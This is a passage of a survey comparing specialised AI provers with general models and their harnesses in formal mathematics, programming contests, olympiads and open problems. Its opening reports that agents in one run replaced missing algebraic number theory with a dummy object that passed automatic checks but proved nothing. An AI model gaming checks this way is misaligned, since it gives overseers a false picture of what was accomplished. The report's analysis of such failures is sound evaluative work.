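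LeanMarathon failed on a third paper, OpenAI's disproof of a conjecture about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. The proof needs a lot of algebraic number theory that Mathlib lacks. The agents replaced the missing theory with a dummy object that passed the automatic checks but proved nothing of interest, and the run stalled.

### The leaders in late 2026

When researchers first released PutnamBench, all the methods they tried together proved less than 1% of its problems, according to the benchmark's website, *PutnamBench*. In December 2025, G-Research's *The Three Horsemen* reported that a simple set-up with a coding agent had proved 213 of the problems, enough for third place at the time. On 25 August 2026, Aleph Prover took first place by proving all 672.

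According to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026), Aleph is a specialised system that the company fine-tuned to prove that computer programs behave correctly, and it also did well on competition mathematics problems. The company hasn't released it to the public. An earlier version already led the rankings, but Requena and colleagues found no paper describing it. It is therefore unclear how much of the result comes from the fine-tuning and how much from the underlying model or the harness.

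Aleph also worked under generous conditions. It could read the original English problems as well as the Lean statements. Logical Intelligence set an initial limit of $100 per problem, restarted the unsolved ones with $300 and then $1,000, and gave the few that remained a last run with up to $500 more. Aleph found 28 Lean statements that didn't match the English, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted its corrections. Earlier systems had attempted the uncorrected versions, some of which may have been impossible to prove, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with Aleph's.

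Newer benchmarks leave more room for improvement. lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* collects difficult theorems, most of which already have a published proof, though not necessarily one in Lean. In November 2026, AxiomProver was first with 264 solved, including the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, a theorem about sets that contain a line segment in every direction. Outside teams submit proofs and lean-eval checks them automatically, so the ranking shows what each system has proved but doesn't adjust for what the teams spent.

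ProofBench, made by the testing company Vals AI, avoids some of these issues. Epoch AI describes it as a private set of 100 problems at advanced undergraduate or graduate level, on which every model gets the same search and code tools and up to 40 turns. Keeping the problems private reduces the risk of leaks, and the common harness makes differences between models easier to interpret. But ProofBench can't measure how well a trained prover would do in the harness its developers built for it. Closed products hold the top places for such complete systems on both PutnamBench and lean-eval. One uses specially trained weights, and the other's developer hasn't described its weights.

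## Competitive programming: hand-built pipelines against general reasoning models

Programming contests limit submissions, so a model that writes thousands of programs for one problem needs a way to choose which to submit. For several years, developers wrote the rules for that choice by hand. OpenAI then found that a newer general model did better with almost no rules. This finding is the main evidence from programming for the shift that Tsoukalas and colleagues describe, though it supports only part of their claim.

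### AlphaCode and the problem of selection

In 2022, DeepMind announced AlphaCode, a system trained to write contest programs. For each problem, AlphaCode generated a huge number of programs, discarded those that failed the examples in the problem statement, grouped the rest by how they behaved, and submitted ten. It placed near the middle of the field on Codeforces, a website that holds rated programming contests. AlphaCode 2, which had a stronger model and a learned score for ranking programs, did better than 85% of participants. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that both systems generated up to a million programs per problem, but Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, give about 100,000 for AlphaCode and up to a million for AlphaCode 2.

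Writing more programs helps only if the system can find the correct ones. If one program in 1,000 is correct, a set of 10,000 will contain about ten correct programs, but 50 picked at random will include one only 5% of the time. Grouping programs by their output improves the odds. When each input has a single right answer, all correct programs print it, while incorrect programs often go wrong in different ways. If a submission fails, the other programs in its group will probably fail too, so the system can try a different group.

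### How o1-ioi chose its submissions

OpenAI built a system along these lines, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). Contestants there have ten hours in total for six problems worth 100 points each. Each problem consists of subtasks, some of them easier versions with, for example, smaller inputs, and the judges count a contestant's best result on each one. OpenAI's system worked as follows:

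1. Before the contest, OpenAI continued the reinforcement learning of its general model o1 on difficult programming problems. The model practised writing, running and correcting programs in C++, and answering in the olympiad's format.
2. The developers split each problem into subtasks, making a copy of the statement for each one and deleting whatever concerned the others.
3. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask (or for each problem, according to another passage of the same report).
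4. The model also wrote programs that generate random test inputs, and others that check whether an input obeys the subtask's limits. The system kept an input if at least 75% of the checkers accepted it, and collected 256 of them.
5. The system ran every candidate program on those inputs and put programs with identical outputs into one cluster.
6. It rated each program with a learned scoring function, and marked it down for errors on the generated inputs and for failing the public tests. A cluster's score was the average for its programs, minus a penalty for each one already submitted.
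7. It submitted the best program from the best cluster, taking the subtasks in turn from the hardest. After solving a subtask, it moved on. If a harder subtask included the solved one, it dropped any program whose outputs disagreed with the solution.

OpenAI set the size of the penalties by simulating the submission process on earlier olympiads and searching for values that scored well. The model wrote the tests, but people decided what it should write and how the system would use the results.

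In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points, placing it in the 49th percentile. Choosing 50 submissions per problem at random would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI relaxed the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, just over the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model had therefore written programs good enough for a gold medal, but its selection rules gained only 57 of the 206 points separating the random-selection average from the score with the relaxed limit.

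### How o3 did without the pipeline

OpenAI later gave the same six problems to o3, a general model that had received more reinforcement learning. For each problem, OpenAI sampled 1,024 answers from the original statement, without splitting it into subtasks, and submitted the 50 that had used the most test-time compute. o3 scored 395.64 points, enough for gold under the contest's submission limit. OpenAI still had to select which answers to submit, but its rule required no knowledge of programming.

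OpenAI also compared its models in simulated Codeforces contests, using the full set of hidden tests. The contests were from December 2023 and 2024, after the models' training data ended.

| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without training for long reasoning | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
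| o1-ioi, full selection strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

The extra training on code added 134 points to o1's rating, and the selection strategy added another 407. The strategy's simplest rule, rejecting any program that failed the public tests, accounted for 285 of those 407 points. The early version of o3 rated 510 points above the complete o1-ioi. On the Elo scale, which is similar, a player with a lead of that size should win about 95% of the time.

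OpenAI found that o3 had developed some checking methods of its own during training. When a solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the outputs of the two on small inputs. The following Python example does this for an easy problem, finding the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list.

```python
import random

def slow(a):                     # tries every stretch of the list
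    return max(sum(a[i:j]) for i in range(len(a))
                           for j in range(i + 1, len(a) + 1))

def fast(a):                     # goes through the list once
    best = current = 0
    for x in a:
        current = max(0, current + x)
        best = max(best, current)
    return best

for trial in range(1000):
    a = [random.randint(-5, 5) for _ in range(random.randint(1, 6))]
    if slow(a) != fast(a):
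        print("Mismatch on", a, "expected", slow(a), "got", fast(a))
        break
```

The slow program would take far too long on a list of a million numbers, but it is hard to get wrong. The fast one mistakenly starts from zero, so for a list containing only −3 it returns 0 instead of −3. Random testing finds a list like this almost at once, and the model can then correct the program before submitting it. In the case OpenAI published, o3 compared its two programs on random strings of up to four letters.

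The clustering in o1-ioi also compared programs, but it did so outside the model, after the programs were finished. It could show that two programs disagreed, but not which was right. Checking against a slow program usually shows which is right, and o3 can use the result while it is still working on the problem. However, small inputs don't show whether a program is fast enough for the contest, and a model that has misread the problem may repeat the mistake in both the slow program and the fast one.

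### What the comparison supports

OpenAI concludes that o3's own methods worked better than the clustering and selection that people had designed for o1-ioi. That is a fair conclusion for this contest, because o3 scored higher with far fewer samples and without instructions on how the olympiad divides its problems.

The two systems differ in much more than their selection rules, though. OpenAI trained o3 with considerably more compute than o1, and o3's reinforcement learning also covered programming, perhaps including the kind of practice OpenAI had added specifically for o1-ioi. The result is therefore evidence against hand-built strategies, but it gives little reason to think that a model doesn't need training on code.

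It also doesn't show how much o1-ioi's pipeline would have helped a better model. To measure that, OpenAI would have had to run o3 with and without it. The pipeline added 407 points to the Codeforces rating of o1-ioi's model, and it might have helped o3 too.

The timing of the tests favours o3. The o1-ioi team had to commit to its approach before seeing the problems, while OpenAI tested o3 after the event. OpenAI used a version of o3 whose training data ended before the olympiad, and searched that data for the problems, so o3 probably hadn't memorised the solutions. But testing after the event, as with Numina-Lean-Agent's run on the Putnam, makes it possible to choose settings based on their results.

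### GenCluster and the value of selection

Selection rules were still very useful for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight general model from OpenAI. Samadi and colleagues at Nvidia built a pipeline called GenCluster around the model and tested it on the 2025 olympiad problems. GenCluster generates 5,000 programs per subtask, or 10,000 to 60,000 per problem, since the 2025 problems had between 2 and 12 subtasks each.

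GenCluster splits the problems, generates tests and forms clusters in much the same way as o1-ioi, but ranks the clusters differently. It represents each cluster by the program that came with the longest reasoning. gpt-oss-120b then compares that program with those of ten randomly chosen other clusters, picking the better program in each pair. GenCluster varies the order of the two programs because language models can favour whichever they read last. It then submits programs from the clusters with the most wins.

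Samadi and colleagues compared this selection method with other ways of choosing 50 submissions per problem from the same programs. The threshold for a gold medal was 438.3.

| Selection method | Score, of 600 |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning, no clusters | 277.36 |
| Largest clusters first | 299.87 |
| Random, no clusters | 300.10 |
| Clusters whose outputs agree most with other programs' | 314.22 |
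| GenCluster, with a random program from each cluster | 406.49 |
| GenCluster, ranking by average score | 441.11 |
| GenCluster | 446.75 |

Ranking clusters by size was no better than choosing at random, and ranking them by majority vote was only slightly better. The score rose sharply when the model itself compared the programs in a tournament. People designed the tournament, but its success depends on a general model's ability to judge code.

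The table also casts doubt on OpenAI's rule for o3, which was to choose the answers with the longest reasoning. For gpt-oss-120b, this rule did worse than random selection, perhaps because the model also reasons at length when it is stuck. The rule did help within a cluster, where all the programs behave alike. A rule this simple may work for one model and hurt another, so o3's result doesn't show that developers can ignore how they select answers.

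A good pipeline could not make up for a weak model. Of the four open models Samadi and colleagues tested, only gpt-oss-120b could have reached gold with 5,000 programs per subtask, even without a limit on submissions. It also needed most of those programs, since GenCluster scored only 332.27 when choosing from 50 per subtask.

### Training smaller models for contests

Some developers have instead trained small models until they could compete with much larger ones. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an Nvidia model that has 30 billion weights and uses 3 billion at a time. The developers first trained it on worked examples, then applied reinforcement learning mostly one domain at a time. When later stages damaged an earlier skill, they had the model learn from the intermediate version that had been best at that skill.

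Nemotron-Cascade 2 scored 439.28 on the 2025 olympiad problems, about one point above the gold threshold. It solved two problems completely and earned partial credit on the other four. Qwen3.5, a general model of similar size, scored 348.6. The ranking reversed on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, where Qwen3.5 solved 69.2% of the tasks and Nemotron-Cascade 2 solved 50.2%.

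That reversal may not be a result of specialising, because the two models started from different foundations. Nemotron-3-Nano, which shares its starting point with Nemotron-Cascade 2, solved only 38.8% of the repair tasks, so the contest training doesn't seem to have harmed this skill. Yang and colleagues also trained Nemotron-Cascade 2 on conversation, science, safety and following instructions, so it is better described as a general model with unusually heavy training in mathematics and code than as a system built only for contests.

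Training accounts for only part of Nemotron-Cascade 2's gold-medal score. In a later Nvidia test, the model averaged about 223 points with a single sample, roughly half its score with extra test-time compute.

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, published in September 2026, provides that later test and measures the effects of training and selection one stage at a time. The Nvidia team collected 22,000 contest problems and had a general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write out its reasoning and solutions. They trained two models to imitate this material, Nano-CC with 30 billion weights and Ultra-CC with 550 billion. They then trained Nano-CC further with reinforcement learning on 2,847 problems, where a program received a reward of 1 if it earned full marks and 0 otherwise.

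In a contest, the models use a strategy called GenCorrect. A model writes up to 200 programs, and the software groups similar ones and submits ten that differ from one another. The judge returns a score for each subtask, and the model receives these scores and three of its earlier programs before it writes the next batch. Five rounds use all 50 allowed submissions.

| Stage, on IOI 2025 | Nano-CC | Ultra-CC |
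|---|---|---|
| Original model, one sample | 130 | 273 |
| After imitation training | 280 | 304 |
| After reinforcement learning | 291 | not tried |
| GenCorrect, one round | 361 | 344 |
| GenCorrect, five rounds | 468 | 502 |

Imitating a general model was much more effective than reinforcement learning and accounted for most of Nano-CC's skill as a specialist. When the team skipped imitation and applied reinforcement learning directly to the original small model, its score rose only from about 130 to 149.

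The larger model, Ultra-CC, gained 31 points from training, compared with 161 for the smaller one. This may be because a model that starts out strong has less to learn from specialized training. But Ultra-CC was also trained on far fewer examples and without reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

With one sample each, several general models beat both specialists. GLM-5.2 averaged 66.0% of the available points, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 56.8% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 55.3%, compared with 50.7% for Ultra-CC and 48.5% for Nano-CC. The Nvidia team removed the 2025 olympiad from their training material, but the general models came out in 2026 and may have been trained on its problems, so their lead could be somewhat inflated. On LiveCodeBench Pro, another collection of contest problems, both specialists scored higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model they learned from,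 but GLM-5.2 was still well ahead.

The main results apply GenCorrect only to Nvidia's models. They show that a specialist model with a good strategy can outscore a general model that gets a single try, but not that it would still do so if both used the strategy. GenCorrect has fewer fixed rules than its predecessors, since the model receives the whole problem and chooses which subtasks to work on. It needs about 1,000 programs per problem, far fewer than GenCluster. Much of its gain comes from the judge's feedback, as in a simple agentic loop.

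### The contests of 2025 and 2026

The best results for general models come from the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where teams of three students share one computer for five hours. A program earns credit only if it passes every hidden test. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems within the same time limit, working from the same PDF as the students and submitting to an official judge. OpenAI said it made no special adjustments for the contest. The winning student team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11, according to the contest-results website CPHOF.

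Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 problems, as many as the teams in second and third place. According to SQ Magazine, several Gemini agents each worked on the problems independently, ran code and improved their solutions over repeated attempts. Neither company has explained its method in detail. If OpenAI made no adjustments, its system did not receive the kind of contest training that o1-ioi did, but it is still unclear how many programs it wrote for each problem and how it chose among them.

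Open models came close when their developers later ran them on the same problems. Nemotron-Cascade 2 solved 10. With GenCorrect, Ultra-CC averaged 9.6 and Nano-CC 9.4, and both stopped improving after two or three rounds, sooner than on the olympiad problems. The Nvidia team suggests that the model gets less information from an all-or-nothing verdict than from a score for each subtask. These results aren't equivalent to a team's place in the contest, because ICPC rules break ties by total time and add 20 minutes for each rejected program on a problem the team eventually solves.

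OpenAI reported a gold medal at the 2025 informatics olympiad, with a score that would have placed sixth among the human contestants. That score is higher than GenCluster's, but Samadi and colleagues note that OpenAI did not disclose the models or the selection method, so the result is much less informative about how general the system was. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, an open model with 671 billion weights, also reached gold level on that year's olympiad and ICPC problems.

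The ICPC scheduled its 2026 finals for 15–20 November in Dubai, and there don't appear to be any published AI results yet. At the 2026 olympiad, held in Tashkent in August, the highest published AI score was 535.4 of 600 points, from a specialised system, a new version of Ultra-CC. The Nvidia team ran it during the contest, before the problems became public, with no internet access and the usual limits on time and submissions. People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) gives the best human score as 498.27, by Xu Qiwen of China. The olympiad did not supervise Nvidia's run or include it in the rankings.

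The team had adapted the system to this contest, testing their choices on the 2025 problems. They retrained Ultra-CC on solutions from GLM-5.2, which scored higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash and wrote shorter answers. They also stored the model's weights at lower precision, which reduced its single-sample score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8% but let each chip generate text 3.7 times as fast. In effect, they accepted slightly worse attempts so they could make more of them, using up to 760 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

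They also changed the last round of GenCorrect. The model wrote 1,000 programs per problem instead of 200, along with test generators, validators and a script for scoring the candidates, and the system submitted the ten highest-ranked programs. This reintroduced many of the components of o1-ioi and GenCluster, but it may not have improved the score. In five runs after the contest, the standard GenCorrect procedure averaged 521.72 points and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, and the live score fell within that range.

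The standard procedure's average was also above the best human score, which suggests that the system didn't need the more elaborate final round to beat that score. It is harder to tell whether it needed specially trained weights. GLM-5.2 still beat the retrained Ultra-CC on the 2025 problems, by 66.0% to 59.4% with one sample each, but the Nvidia team did not report a run of GLM-5.2 on the 2026 problems.

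## The record in live mathematics contests and on open problems

Organisers of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) set new problems every year, and an open problem has no complete solution for a model to memorise. Success on either is strong evidence of what a system can do, but much weaker evidence of why it succeeded, because developers rarely repeat a run with only the model or only the harness changed.

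Adamczewski and Bloom list five further weaknesses in using announced solutions to open problems as evidence, four of which they take from a lecture by Terence Tao. Developers announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose their costs. Outsiders can't tell how far mathematicians steered the model, or how much of the solution was already in the literature. Different models seldom attempt the same problems.

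### The International Mathematical Olympiad

IMO contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and the geometry solver AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six, enough for a silver medal. Experts first translated the problems into Lean by hand. The systems then took two or three days, according to Estado de Minas' *IA alcança humanos e gabarita Olimpíada Internacional de Matemática* (2026), an AFP news report.

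*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes the system OpenAI used a year later as an experimental general-purpose reasoning model. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Scientific American reports that it worked in the same two sessions as the students, without internet access or mathematical software, and scored 35 of 42 points, the minimum for gold. Of the 630 contestants, 26 scored higher. Three former IMO medallists graded the proofs for OpenAI. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think also scored 35, and its result was officially certified.

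*OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, attributes OpenAI's result to general techniques for using more test-time compute and for handling answers that are hard to check. In about a year, the time OpenAI's models could spend reasoning about mathematics grew from six seconds to around a hundred minutes.

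Google DeepMind's change of approach is the most informative part of this record. The laboratory already had specialised systems that did well at this contest, but a version of its general model scored higher, in less time and without translators. However, the 2025 problems were different and the model was a year newer. The score also doesn't show how much olympiad material was in the model's training data.

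In 2026, two Chinese companies announced perfect scores of 42 at the Shanghai olympiad, Huawei for its Celia system and the social network RedNote for its model dots-note-3.0. Estado de Minas reports that the companies received the problems after the contestants had sat the exam and had to return their answers by a deadline. Seven of the 666 human contestants also scored 42. RedNote said no large language model had previously achieved a perfect score in the IMO's official evaluation.

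*RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) describes dots-note-3.0 as a test version and the lightest of three related models, which RedNote built for different uses and computing budgets. RedNote has promised to release the model openly, but until then outsiders can't tell how much contest training it received or what harness it needed. They can't tell this for Celia either, which Huawei describes only as an AI system. The press reports give no running time or cost for either entry.

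### First Proof

Olympiad problems are written to be solvable in a few hours, so a group of mathematicians set up First Proof to test AI on lemmas from their own research whose proofs they hadn't published. Eleven mathematicians released the first ten problems in February 2026. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the mathematicians solved them.

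OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems, and expert reviewers judged about five of its solutions correct. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* describes a "chaotic sprint" in which human prompting broke the challenge's rules, and reports that OpenAI later believed a simple prompting strategy would be enough. According to Liu, a majority of assessors accepted each of six solutions from Google's research agent Aletheia. A model with human help and a model in an elaborate harness therefore did about equally well, and neither result shows what either model could have done alone.

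For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers allowed only publicly available models and ran the systems themselves. OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to these terms. Adamczewski and Bloom report that thirty referees assessed 39 submissions, with two or three referees per submission, and did not know which system had written each one. The referees could pass a proof that needed only minor corrections, as a journal would.

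The results include a rough comparison of harnesses. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of the ten problems. IMProofBench, built by researchers at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, used the same model but let it consult a "council" of other models, including Claude and Gemini, when it got stuck, and solved six or seven. The scores are ranges because some proofs were borderline, and a gap of about two problems in ten could easily be luck.

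Even if the gap is real, it doesn't show how a harness compares with a bare model because, as Howlett explains, ChatGPT-5.5 Pro already combines several models in a framework that OpenAI hasn't described. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, says that these extra models make the AI persist with a problem. In one case, the AI completed an approach that the problem's authors had thought of but found too tedious to pursue. Persistence was also one of h1's main advantages over Claude Code in Lean, so a simple loop might provide some of the same benefit.

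Liu gives more direct comparisons from research mathematics, using three open-source harnesses that Liu helped develop. Rethlas is a loop in which one model writes a proof in ordinary language and another checks it. Danus coordinates agents that share a graph of verified facts. Pharos is a version of Danus redesigned for stronger models. All three run on general models.

| Problem | Model without the harness | Model with the harness |
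|---|---|---|
| Cocharacters, in the theory of algebraic groups | GPT-5.5 Pro: wrong proof | GPT-5.5 in Rethlas: correct proof in 44 minutes |
| Polynomials of matroids | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra: incomplete | GPT-5.6 Sol in Rethlas: counterexample in 5 hours |
| Tangent classes of matroids | GPT-5.5 Pro: no solution | GPT-5.5 in Danus: solved in about 5 days |
| New proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, an existing theorem | GPT-6 Astra with expert guidance: no solution | GPT-6 Astra in Pharos: new proof in 20 hours |

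Matroids are structures that generalise linear independence. The two Rethlas cases suggest that a fairly simple loop can be enough, while the other two favour a more elaborate harness. Because Liu selected the cases, they show that a harness can help but not how often it does. The longer runs probably also used far more computing than the models did on their own, and Liu's table doesn't show whether repeated attempts by the bare model would have worked as well.

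### Erdős problems

In January 2026, the general model GPT-5.2 Pro found proofs of several Erdős problems, and Harmonic's specialised system Aristotle translated them into formal proofs in Lean. Liu writes that mathematicians generally regard these problems as relatively easy. Problem 397, for example, turned out to be a question from the 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. Problem 728 was open, but known methods were enough to solve it.

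Systematic searches had low success rates. Aletheia solved four open problems without human help in a study of 700, and AlphaProof Nexus proved nine of 353 formal statements. Adamczewski and Bloom observe that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure, and that the solutions only slightly modified familiar techniques. Making many attempts helps more on a list of problems like this than on a single famous problem, because a system can skip the hard ones and still solve others.

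In problem 90, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. His unit distance conjecture was that the maximum is n^(1+o(1)), where the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture by constructing sets of points with more such pairs. The construction uses algebraic number theory, and nine mathematicians verified and explained it. Adamczewski and Bloom call the solutions to this problem and two others, 146 and 183, a watershed, because all three were famous in their fields and the subject of numerous papers.

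Days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported that its general model Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. If both laboratories' models could do this, success probably didn't depend on one laboratory's harness. But neither result shows how much of a harness the task required.

In July, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that Claude Fable 5, a public general model, had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is that if a certain determinant formed from a polynomial map's derivatives is a non-zero constant, the map can be undone by another polynomial map. The counterexample is an explicit map in three dimensions, so others could check it directly, and they verified it in the proof assistant Isabelle within a day. Experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which the counterexample doesn't settle.

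### OpenAI's release of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts containing 372 families of results, across most broad areas of mathematics. OpenAI also disclosed that it had attempted about 4,000 problems, a figure most such announcements omit, which makes the success rate roughly 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Full solutions therefore account for about 6% of the problems attempted.

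These rates depend heavily on the choice of problems. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% rate with 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement, but they also describe the 4,000 as major open problems. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples. Most of the rest prove or disprove general statements, so the model wasn't mainly finding single objects that a computer could easily check. OpenAI published complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results. Within days of the release, it withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts and revised fourteen.

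OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* calls the system an "internal frontier model". OpenAI says it is working to release the model, which suggests it built the model for more than this one project. It hasn't disclosed how it trained the model, so outsiders can't tell how much of the training concerned mathematics.

More is known about the harness, mostly from the amount of computing used. OpenAI estimates that the average result used as much as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues put this very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens, and infer that OpenAI can't have used the enormous groups of agents it had used before. In September, a large swarm of agents had produced OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The Lean version of the proof is about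 230,000 lines long.

The October announcement links to that work as the source of its model, so OpenAI was apparently using the same model with very different amounts of harness around it. This fits the AlphaProof Nexus experiment, where the elaborate agent's advantage was on the hardest problem. The OpenAI comparison isn't controlled, because the company hasn't reported how the model did on Navier–Stokes without the swarm.

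Results also vary widely around the average. One manuscript proves a quasi-Riemann hypothesis, an important step towards the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI says this result did not come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it needed far more than three hours. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), it is also one of the better-understood results in the release because human experts have unpacked the proof.

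OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results. Those records can help mathematicians see how the model reached particular proofs, but not whether a simpler loop would have done as well on the other 362, or whether the same loop with a public model would have solved any of them.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from a set of well-understood "trivial" zeros, they all lie in the vertical strip of the complex plane where the real part is between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that the other zeros all lie on the line in the middle of the strip, where the real part is 1/2.

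AI systems had produced two partial results earlier in 2026. In August, Anthropic asked an unreleased Claude model to work on the Riemann hypothesis. The model couldn't prove it, but raised the known minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model worked over two Claude Code sessions. It tried 650 ideas that failed, then coordinated about 60 subagents, and wrote 31 million tokens in all. Two Anthropic mathematicians examined the result, and a third employee formalised it in Lean with Claude's help. This was a general model in a general coding agent, though the use of subagents made the setup more complex than a simple loop.

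OpenAI's quasi-Riemann result followed in October. It shows that no nontrivial zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8 and, by symmetry, that none has a real part below 1/8. Mathematicians could previously exclude only thin regions at the edges of the critical strip, which narrow as the imaginary part grows in size.

On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, attributes the result to patient prompting of an unreleased Anthropic model. Neither the model's training nor the harness around it is public.

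The main evidence of who did what is Alpöge's own account, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had found a simpler "toy" setting in which two quite different ideas could work together, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The timeline in his note runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November.

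The argument derives from Stepanov's method for proving an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields. That method uses polynomials that vanish several times at the same point, a property called multiplicity. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains that multiplicity has no obvious meaning for whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, which carry functions associated with one group of symmetries to another. For a sum over the prime powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, so a sum up to one million would need about a thousand lifts.

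Alpöge writes that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He and Claude drafted a prose explanation, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he chose not to publish it. Instead, he released the proof as 17 million lines of uncommented Lean in 175,187 files. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, estimates that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. The shortage of Lean examples was once a major reason to train special provers. A general model helped write a proof on this scale, which is strong evidence that such provers are no longer necessary for formalisation.

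Within a day, Lean's users and developers certified the proof. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. The proof uses the statement of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined carefully.
2. Dozens of people compiled the files without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
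3. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the statement and its Mathlib dependencies. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
4. Lean's kernel and several independent proof checkers accepted the exported proof. Two of the checkers come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one, provided that standard set theory is sound.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the fourth check, which used nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, took less than 28 minutes, surprisingly quick for a proof of this size. He recorded each test in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein ran separate tests at the University of Waterloo, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), in which nanoda checked about 1.5 million definitions and theorems without finding an error.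 A shortened version of the proof followed on 25 November.

These checks establish that the theorem is true, but not how much Alpöge's guidance mattered. Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that the proof required extensive guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician, and that current AI could not have found it alone. Alpöge's account supports the first claim, since he chose the direction that led to the proof. It doesn't establish the second, because nobody has reported giving the same model the same amount of computing without him.

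Anthropic's August run comes closest to such a test. The model, which apparently worked with little guidance, failed to prove the hypothesis. But the run took place before OpenAI published the result that begins Alpöge's timeline, and Alpöge may have used a stronger model. To separate the contributions, Anthropic would have to rerun the November model from the same starting point, without exposure to the published proof, once with no mathematician and once with a different one.

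## What each kind of system costs

A research group that rents a general model pays by the token. A group that trains its own prover pays for staff, chips and experiments before it proves anything, and may then pay less for each theorem. The costs to compare are training, computing per attempt, engineering and upkeep, and human checking.

### Who pays for what

The vendor of a general model pays to train it and recovers the money from all its users, so a mathematician who rents the model covers only a tiny part of the training cost through the token price. A group that trains a prover bears the cost of that training alone, although it rarely starts from scratch. Goedel-Prover-V2 began as the general model Qwen3, and ByteDance built Seed-Prover 1.5's natural-language prover from a general model of its own. The remaining work is still considerable. *Seed-Prover 1.5* describes new training data,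 an interface to Lean and separate training for two models.

The renter of a general model pays for computing by the token and pays nothing between jobs. The owner of a prover pays for chips even when they are idle, so each proof is cheap only if there is enough work to keep them busy.

Using a rented model can still take substantial engineering. Ganguly and colleagues trained no models, but their hardest proofs used more than 300 subagents, too many for one machine to serve, so they built a service that spreads Lean checks over a pool of servers and adds servers as demand grows. The servers keep Mathlib loaded because loading it takes tens of seconds, while a check on a ready server takes about 0.2 seconds. A simple loop working on one theorem needs much less engineering.

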